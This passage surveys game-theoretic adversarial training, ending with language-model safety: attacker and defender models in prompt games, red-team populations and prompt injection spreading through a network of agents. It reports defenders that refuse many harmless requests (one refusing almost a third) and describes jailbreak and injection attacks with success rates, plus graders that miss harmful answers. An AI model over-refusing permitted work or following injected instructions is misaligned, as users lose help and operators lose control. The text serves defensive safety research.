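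Each method had three training runs, each with 100 million steps of shared initial training and 1.3 billion steps of training against opponents. Measuring the win rates took up to 6% more. In tests against learned opponents, both population methods balanced pursuit and evasion better than training against the latest opponent did. They also kept a higher average success rate when the starting positions varied and when the researchers retrained the policies for a larger arena.

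The policies then controlled two real quadrotors, each weighing about 40 grams, over 42 flights without further training. The pursuer caught evaders that reached 3.31 metres per second. These flights show the learned behaviour carries over from simulation, but 42 flights can't establish a worst case. The comparisons also relied mainly on existing opponents, and an attacker trained against the final policy might do better.

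### Choosing which alerts to investigate

In network defence, the actions are usually discrete, but there can be enormous numbers of them. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019), an early use of double oracle with deep reinforcement learning, considers a defender who can investigate only a few of the alerts that an intrusion detector raises. If the defender always prioritises alerts in the same order, an attacker can choose attacks whose alerts rank too low to be investigated.

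In each period, the attacker chooses attacks within a budget, and these attacks add alerts to a large number of false ones. The defender sees only how many alerts of each type are waiting, while the attacker also knows which attacks are in progress. The defender catches an attack if it investigates at least one alert that the attack caused. For example, a web attack in the study causes 6 alerts of a type that also has about 1,600 false alerts per half hour. The attack escapes about 11% of the time if the defender checks 500 alerts of this type at random, and about 68% of the time if it checks 100.

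A network can't score every possible set of alerts because there are far too many. Tong and colleagues therefore had the defender's network output the share of the budget for each type of alert, and the attacker's network output a probability for each attack. Each best response trained for 500 episodes of 400 steps, and the double oracle loop stopped in fewer than 15 rounds. They repeated every experiment with 20 seeds.

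The first case study used recorded network traffic and Suricata, an open-source intrusion detector. With the alerts that were never false removed, it had seven types of attack and seven types of alert. There were about 92,000 false alerts per half hour, and the main experiments let the defender investigate about 1,000. The double oracle mixture reduced the defender's losses by roughly half compared with dividing the budget equally between alert types. Following Suricata's own priorities led to greater losses than the equal division. The two types with top priority produce about 48,000 false alerts per half hour, so the defender uses the whole budget on them and never investigates the web attack.

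When the defender misjudged the attacker's budget, its losses rose by only about 5%. The mixture also did better than both alternatives against simpler attackers, who divided their budget equally or chose the most damaging attacks first.

The second case study involved credit card fraud, with three types of attack and three types of alert. Here the mixture typically beat the alternatives, including two older game-theoretic methods, by at least 25%. One of these methods, RIO, did 8% to 13% better than the mixture when the attacker chose the most damaging frauds first. But when the defender had a large budget, a more careful attacker could worsen RIO's result by nearly 18%. A defender might therefore prefer RIO if it is sure that its attackers are unsophisticated.

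The attacker in the main tests used the same learning algorithm as the attackers in the double oracle loop, so the reported losses could be too low, especially because the search for attacks was small by current standards.

### MetaDOAR on large networks

The alert study groups everything into a few types. In a more detailed simulation, each player chooses individual devices and what to do with them. With 1,000 devices, there are 2^1000 possible subsets, before counting the available exploits and repairs.

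*CyGym* (2025) tackled this with DOAR, a double oracle method for the simulator of the same name. A critic, which is a network that estimates the value of an action, guides a search through possible combinations. The search improves one part of the combined action at a time and keeps several promising candidates. DOAR still has to consider every device, so it becomes slow on large networks. Lanier and Vorobeychik reduced this work with MetaDOAR, which chooses a few devices first:

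1. A small network turns basic facts about each device i into a list of numbers z_i. The facts include its number of connections, whether the player can see it and whether the attacker controls it.
2. Another network turns the player's current observation o into a list h(o) of the same length.
3. Each device gets the score z_i · h(o) + b, where b is a learned constant.
4. DOAR searches only the k visible devices with the highest scores.

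In the standard setting, the number of devices chosen, k, is the base-10 logarithm of the total number of devices, rounded up, which gives 3 out of 1,000 and 5 out of 20,000. The selector learns by predicting the reward at each step from the average score of the chosen devices. If the reward is higher than predicted, the scores of all the chosen devices rise, including those that contributed nothing. Lanier and Vorobeychik call this a heuristic and don't claim that it converges.

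The method was tested in a scenario named after Volt Typhoon, a hacking group. Episodes lasted 100 steps, and the double oracle loop ran for 10 to 15 rounds. The competing methods, which included standard ones for training many agents together, had the same number of rounds and steps.

| Devices | MetaDOAR | DOAR | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51.52 | 24.88 | 50.01 |
| 50 | 2.97 | 0.008 | 2.27 |
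| 100 | 1.50 | 0.996 | 0.96 |
| 1,000 | 0.140 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The figures are average payoffs per device at the equilibrium each method found. MetaDOAR did best at every network size, but the experiments used only two seeds, and with 10 devices the error margins are larger than 20.

It is hard to judge the defender from these payoffs because Lanier and Vorobeychik average them over the attacker and the defender. They describe the game as zero-sum, which would make that average always zero. The positive values suggest that the simulator's scoring isn't zero-sum, in which case the minimax guarantee doesn't apply. The average could also rise because the attacker does better. To find out whether MetaDOAR defends a network well, a tester would have to report the defender's payoff separately and train new attackers against the final mixture.

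The savings in computation are clearer. With 1,000 devices, MetaDOAR took about 1.3 milliseconds and 1.4 gigabytes of memory in measurements made while building the payoff table, and both figures changed little with the size of the network. With 20,000 devices, several competing methods ran out of memory. Lanier and Vorobeychik measured only speed and memory at that size, not payoffs. The savings help because filling in the payoff table takes up most of the computation.

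Part of the saving comes from reusing the critic's stored estimates. MetaDOAR discards a stored estimate after 50 steps, or sooner if something changes on the device or its direct neighbours. Discarding the estimates for devices within ten connections of a change, instead of one, took about 20% more time and hardly affected the average payoff (138.9 instead of 136.0).

Choosing more devices made little difference. On the network with 1,000 devices, the total payoff was 138.7 with 3 devices, 138.9 with 15 and 135.1 with 150. DOAR, which considers all 1,000, had a total of about 70. The benefit therefore doesn't seem to depend on picking exactly the right three devices. It may come from excluding most devices, but there were no tests with between 150 and 1,000.

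### What the equilibrium mixture contributes

A double oracle defender trains against more attackers than an ordinary robust policy and usually trains for longer. It also weights the attackers by the restricted equilibrium and deploys a mixture of policies. None of the studies in this section varies these four factors one at a time.

The quadrotor study gives the best evidence about the number of opponents. With nearly equal training, facing a population worked better than facing only the latest opponent, even though nobody computed an equilibrium. The laser tag experiments of Lanctot and colleagues also support this, since a single policy trained against mixtures kept most of the benefit. Facing varied opponents therefore seems to help by itself.

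GRAD's lead could come from this variety, longer training, the equilibrium weights or the final mixture. Liang and colleagues varied only the limits on the attack, so their experiments don't separate these causes. Andam and colleagues trained strong single policies in just 2 million steps, which suggests that the method of training each policy can also matter a great deal.

The alert study compared double oracle mostly with fixed rules, so its results don't separate the effect of learning from the effect of mixing policies. Tong and colleagues attribute most of the gain to policies that react to the current alerts, which a single learned policy could also do. In the MetaDOAR experiments, every method ran inside the same double oracle loop, so the differences between methods come from how they trained best responses, not from the equilibrium mixture.

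A direct test would give four defenders the same total number of training steps. The first would train against the latest attacker, and the second against all attackers equally often. The third and fourth would both train against the equilibrium mixture of attackers, but the third would deploy its best single policy and the fourth its mixture of policies. Comparing the second and third would show the effect of the equilibrium weights, and comparing the third and fourth would show the effect of deploying a mixture. With a test as thorough as that of Andam and colleagues, attacking all four defenders on three robots would take about 16,600 CPU-hours per training seed.

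## Language models attacked through prompts

An attacker of a language model can write the whole input, whereas the attacker in the robot experiments altered numbers by a small amount. In the simplest prompt game, an attacker model writes a prompt a, a defender model writes an answer d, and a grader, usually another language model, gives the pair a score r(a, d) between −1 and 1. The defender's objective is to maximize the score, and the attacker's is to minimize it. An unsafe answer scores −1, and a safe answer scores at least 0, with a higher score if it is helpful.

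The attacker usually rewrites a given request. Many of these requests are harmless, because a defender that saw only harmful ones could win by refusing everything.

### The defender moves second

The defender reads the whole prompt before it answers, so a single model can do better than a mixture. Suppose A1 and A2 in the game solved by hand are two prompts, and D1 and D2 are two language models. Mixing the models guarantees 60. A single model that answered A1 as D1 does and A2 as D2 does would score 90 and 80, so it would guarantee 80.

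In general, a defender who gives the best answer to every prompt guarantees

V = min over a of max over d of r(a, d),

and no mixture can guarantee more. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* makes a similar point about its own game, AdvGame. The defender's problem splits into a separate problem for each prompt, and the solution doesn't depend on how often the attacker sends that prompt.

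Mixing can still help if no single network has the capacity to combine the strengths of D1 and D2. Randomising can also help if the right answer depends on something the prompt doesn't reveal. For example, a request for help with a locked phone might come from its owner or from a thief. Suppose helping the owner or refusing the thief scores 1, any other outcome scores 0, and the attacker chooses who asks. Always helping or always refusing guarantees only 0, but helping at random half the time guarantees an average of 0.5. One model can do this by sampling its answer, so several networks aren't needed here either. The AdvGame solution depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful. The defender is shown neither, so the solution applies only when the prompt makes both clear.

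The attacker's mixture, by contrast, keeps the defender training on prompts from both old and new attackers. Without it, the defender may forget how to handle an old style of attack when the attacker moves on to a new one, because all the defender's answers come from the same weights, which are trained only on the prompts it receives.

### Two safety theorems

The safety theorem in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* applies to a Nash equilibrium of the prompt game. It assumes that a bare refusal scores zero, and the proof is short:

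1. Suppose the equilibrium defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt, for a score of −1.
2. The attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score can't be above −1.
3. A defender who refuses everything scores 0 against any attacker.
4. The defender could therefore gain by switching, which contradicts the equilibrium.

Language models usually sample their answers, so the same prompt may get a safe answer one time and an unsafe one the next. The proof then shows only that the average score on each prompt is at least 0. Suppose the attacker always sends a prompt for which refusal is the best answer, and the value of the game is 0. On some other prompt, the defender gives a perfect answer worth 1 half the time and an unsafe answer worth -1 the other half. The average is 0, so the attacker has no reason to switch to that prompt, and the players are in equilibrium even though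 half the answers to it are unsafe.

In *MAGIC*, Wen, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by using a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the defender must give a best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. They assume that every prompt has a safe fallback answer that scores at least 0. A best answer scores at least as high as the fallback, so every answer the defender might give is safe.

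The training rewards have to fit these assumptions. Both systems give the defender h points for a safe answer and −h for an unsafe one, plus f points for correctly deciding whether to refuse and −f for deciding wrongly.

| Answer | Score | h = 2, f = 1 | h = 1, f = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, right decision | h + f | 3 | 3 |
| Safe, wrong decision | h − f | 1 | −1 |
| Unsafe, right decision | f − h | −1 | 1 |
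| Unsafe, wrong decision | −h − f | −3 | −3 |

The third row covers a harmful answer to a harmless request. If h is larger than f, the score is positive exactly when the answer is safe. If f is larger, a needless refusal scores below zero and a harmful answer can score above zero, so a non-negative score no longer means the answer is safe.

An appendix to *Chasing Moving Targets* extends the theorem to a game with rules for both players. The defender must not refuse harmless requests, and the attacker must remain able to write harmless prompts. The appendix states that the theorem applies unchanged, but the proof uses a defender who refuses everything and an attacker who always sends the same, possibly harmful, prompt, and the rules forbid both. Wen and colleagues' assumption fits this game better because the fallback can be a refusal for harmful requests and a brief, safe answer for harmless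 ones.

### When the grader is wrong

Both theorems are about the grader's score. If the grader labels a harmful answer safe, an equilibrium defender may give that answer. The attacker gets no reward for finding a prompt that elicits it, because only answers labeled harmful count. Self-play therefore gives neither player a reason to expose the grader's errors, however long training runs.

In the standard version of AdvGame, the grader sees two answers and chooses the better one. Attacks succeeded more often against a version trained with a grader that scored each answer separately. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the success rate was 14.1% with separate scoring and 4.7% with the standard version. On disguised requests from the WildJailbreak dataset, the rates were 30.8% and 8.5%. The training curves looked better with separate scoring, but this was misleading because they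 came from a different grader.

Wen and colleagues' results are a reason for similar caution. They tested three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on HarmBench requests that no attacker had rewritten. Qwen3Guard, a safety classifier, graded one test, and GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, graded another. The second version in the table was trained with Self-RedTeam, the method from *Chasing Moving Targets*.

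| Model | Harmful answers according to Qwen3Guard | According to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 25.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 4.7% | 19.4% |
| MAGIC | 1.9% | 13.4% |

The graders give similar results for the original model but not for the trained ones. The two tests may have used different settings, but any such change hardly affected the original model's results. Both training methods may have taught the defender to give answers that safety classifiers accept but GPT-4o rejects. Qwen3Guard also supplied the reward for MAGIC, but Self-RedTeam trained with another classifier, WildGuard, so overfitting to Qwen3Guard can't explain the whole pattern.

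The gains also don't appear to be specific to one classifier. *Chasing Moving Targets* reports that a defender trained with Qwen3Guard did better on 8 of 11 safety measures than one trained with WildGuard, even though WildGuard did the grading. But the two classifiers may miss the same failures.

### Stopping short of equilibrium

Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium. Suppose it stops with an exploitability of e. The ceiling is at least 0, because the defender could refuse everything, so the floor, which is the defender's average score on the worst prompt, is at least −e. This only weakly limits the share of unsafe answers. If a defender gives an unsafe answer (scored −1) with probability p and a perfect one (scored 1) otherwise, its average is 1 − 2p, so p can be as high as (1 + e)/2. With e = 0.1, up to 55% of its answers to that prompt could be unsafe.

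The subgame-perfect version gives a much better limit. If the defender's average score on every prompt is within e of the best possible, at most a fraction e of its answers are unsafe, because each unsafe answer scores at least 1 point less than the fallback.

However, training raises the average score over the prompts that the attacker sends, not the score on every prompt. An unsafe answer can score up to 2 points less than a perfect one, so a defender that averages 0.01 points below perfect could still fail every time on a style that makes up 0.5% of the attacker's prompts. Styles that the attacker never uses don't affect the average.

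### Systems with one attacker and one defender

Self-RedTeam, MAGIC and AdvGame each train one attacker and one defender together. None of them keeps a population of old networks or solves a payoff table for an equilibrium, so their results don't test double oracle.

| | Self-RedTeam | MAGIC | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | One, in both roles | Two | Two |
| Updates | Both roles together | One network at a time | Both networks together |
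| Main reward | Zero-sum | Zero-sum | Not zero-sum |

AdvGame isn't zero-sum because its designers think a zero-sum attacker could win too easily by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. AdvGame instead rewards the attacker when the defender helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The attacker therefore doesn't search for the defender's lowest possible score, and its success rate is only weak evidence of how low that score is.

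All three papers report tests on WildJailbreak, which contains both harmful and harmless requests written to look like attacks.

| Method and model | Harmful requests that succeed, before and after training | Harmless requests answered, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4% → 48.9% | 99.2% → 97.9% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1% → 19.8% | 99.2% → 96.8% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 69.6% → 8.5% | 100% → 94.4% |
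| AdvGame, Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% → 6.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

We can't compare the methods precisely across rows, because each paper used its own grading. The same original Qwen model failed on 86.4% of harmful requests in one paper and about 70% in the others. Training clearly helped within each row, but in the last row the defender also began refusing almost a third of harmless requests.

Attacks that adapt to the defender still succeed often. The gradient-based attack GCG succeeded on 61.6% of HarmBench requests against the original Qwen model, and AdvGame training cut this to 25.3%. Self-RedTeam did slightly better against GCG, at 23.4%, but AdvGame did much better against attacks in readable language.

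Wen and colleagues also tested an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation and tries ten strategies per request. For 94.9% of requests, at least one strategy worked against the original model. The figure was 89.9% against Self-RedTeam and 85.4% against MAGIC, so none of these models is close to the perfectly safe defender in the theorems.

### Does the attacker need to learn?

Each paper also trained a defender against attacks that didn't improve. Self-RedTeam used a fixed set of prompts, MAGIC froze an attacker that had already learned 20 rewriting styles, and AdvGame trained its attacker only to produce the right format. The table shows the share of harmful WildJailbreak requests that succeeded.

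| Method and model | Attacks that don't improve | Attacker that learns |
|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% |
| AdvGame, Qwen2.5-7B | 16.6% | 8.5% |
| MAGIC, Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7% | 19.8% |

In MAGIC, training against a frozen attacker produced a defender that resisted more attacks than the full method's defender but refused more harmless requests. It answered 81.2% of the harmless requests in XSTest, another test set, compared with 94.5% for the full method. The learning attacker mainly helped the defender distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

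Training the defender alongside the attacker also makes the attacks more varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets*, an attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its prompts. When the two trained together through self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

AdvGame generates its training data from a moving average of each network's recent weights, and this choice mattered more than whether the attacker learned. When the current weights generated the data instead, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 8.5% to 49.5%. The AdvGame paper suggests that averaging makes training more stable. Averaging may also work a little like a population, since the opponent then reflects several recent versions rather than only the latest.

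### Populations of red and blue teams

In an early project, *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied the full PSRO loop to language models. They built a population of attackers (the red team) and a population of defenders (the blue team) from models with 3 billion parameters, and trained each new model with PPO.

Each episode was a conversation with three exchanges. The first prompt came from a dataset written by people, and the red team wrote the other two. A toxicity model scored each answer, giving positive scores to harmful ones. Red-team models also received a bonus for prompts that differed from those of other models in their population.

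After 15 rounds, measured exploitability had fallen from 6.2 to about 0.8 on the toxicity scale, though the true figure may be higher. The share of harmful answers to the human-written prompts fell from 52% to 1%. In the later exchanges, the final red team still succeeded about 10% of the time against the final blue team. It succeeded 70% of the time against the original blue team, compared with 40% for the original red team.

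Ma and colleagues also compared these models with models trained against one fixed opponent. A defender trained against a fixed attacker easily beat that attacker, with an average toxicity of −9.65, but lost to a red team from the PSRO loop, at +7.43. An attacker trained against a fixed defender beat that defender, at +10.02, but lost to a PSRO blue team, at −6.90. As in laser tag, models that trained against one partner did badly against others. The results don't separate the benefit of equilibrium weights from that of facing opponents that improve. The same toxicity model supplied the reward and measured success, so the results miss any toxicity it fails to detect.

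### Prompt injection in a network of agents

Attackers can also use prompt injection, hiding instructions in a web page or file that a language-model agent reads. Lanier and colleagues, who developed Regret-Weighted Payoff Sampling, model this as a game on a network of such agents. An agent that follows the injected instructions works for the attacker, can pass the instructions on to other agents, and may still finish its normal task. The defender can audit, reprompt, reset or isolate agents. The attacker can't see resets, so it has to probe the network to find out which agents it still controls.

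Here the defender sees only noisy signs that something may be wrong and doesn't read the injected instructions before acting. It can therefore benefit from randomising which agents it audits.

Lanier and colleagues measured how many payoffs a solver needs. They started with 7 defender policies and 7 attacker policies, and already knew 36 of the 49 payoffs in the table. Their method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more payoff. When it chose payoffs to simulate at random but predicted the others in the same way, it needed to simulate four.

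This exploitability covers only deviations to the 14 policies in the table, so a newly trained attack could do much more damage. The game also isn't zero-sum, so the equilibrium doesn't guarantee the defender a minimum score. The result supports the sampling method but doesn't show that any of the defences is robust.

### Language models as best-response oracles

Language models can also take over the search for best responses. *Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to write each new policy as a computer program. The model receives the rules of the game and the current opponents' code, or a summary of that code. The system tests the program against the mixture of opponents and can prompt the model to revise it. The strongest version uses AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly modifies programs and keeps those that score well.

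One test was Leduc poker over 100 hands, which gives a player time to learn an opponent's habits. The final mixtures played against three fixed opponents: a near-equilibrium player, one that always calls and one that folds whenever it can.

| How the loop finds best responses | Average result | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, one attempt | 40.4 | 19.6 |
| Language model, up to ten revisions | 43.8 | 9.8 |
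| Language model with AlphaEvolve | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| Deep reinforcement learning | 13.3 | 58.4 |

The near-equilibrium player itself averaged 39.8 with no losses. The written programs earned more because they adapt to weak opponents. An opponent could exploit this by faking a habit and then changing it. None of the three opponents does this, so the programs' true worst case may be considerably lower.

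Information about the opponents was essential. In 1,000-round matches of rock-paper-scissors against 43 hand-written programs, a version that wrote programs without this information lost by as many as 614 points, while the AlphaEvolve version lost by at most 25.

People can read these programs and check how they make decisions, which is hard with a neural network. Hennes and colleagues note that the method depends on the language model and the prompt, and that nobody knows whether it scales to games with very large observations. The method may therefore not yet work with a walking robot's raw sensor data.

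*Game-Theoretic Co-Evolution for LLM-Based Heuristic Discovery* (Ke, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar loop to planning problems such as finding a short route through many cities. One player has programs that solve the problems, and the other has programs that generate hard examples. The payoff is the percentage by which a solution is worse than a reference solution. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes new programs for both players, and the loop ran for eight rounds.

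The comparison method used the same program search but trained on a fixed distribution of examples. On routes with 201 to 500 cities, its solutions were on average 1.99% longer than the reference, compared with 0.49% for the game-based method. On a hard packing problem where the items arrive in order of size, the solver trained on the fixed distribution used 40.0% more boxes than the reference, and the solver trained with the game used 12.5% more. The game-based method also did better when both methods had the same running time.

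Ke and colleagues then removed the old programs, so each side trained only against the other's latest one. This version still did better than training on fixed examples, but it did worse than the full method, especially on larger and more structured routes. Among the experiments in this section, this comparison is the closest to a test of what a population adds to self-play, although the opponents generate hard planning problems rather than attacks on a language model.
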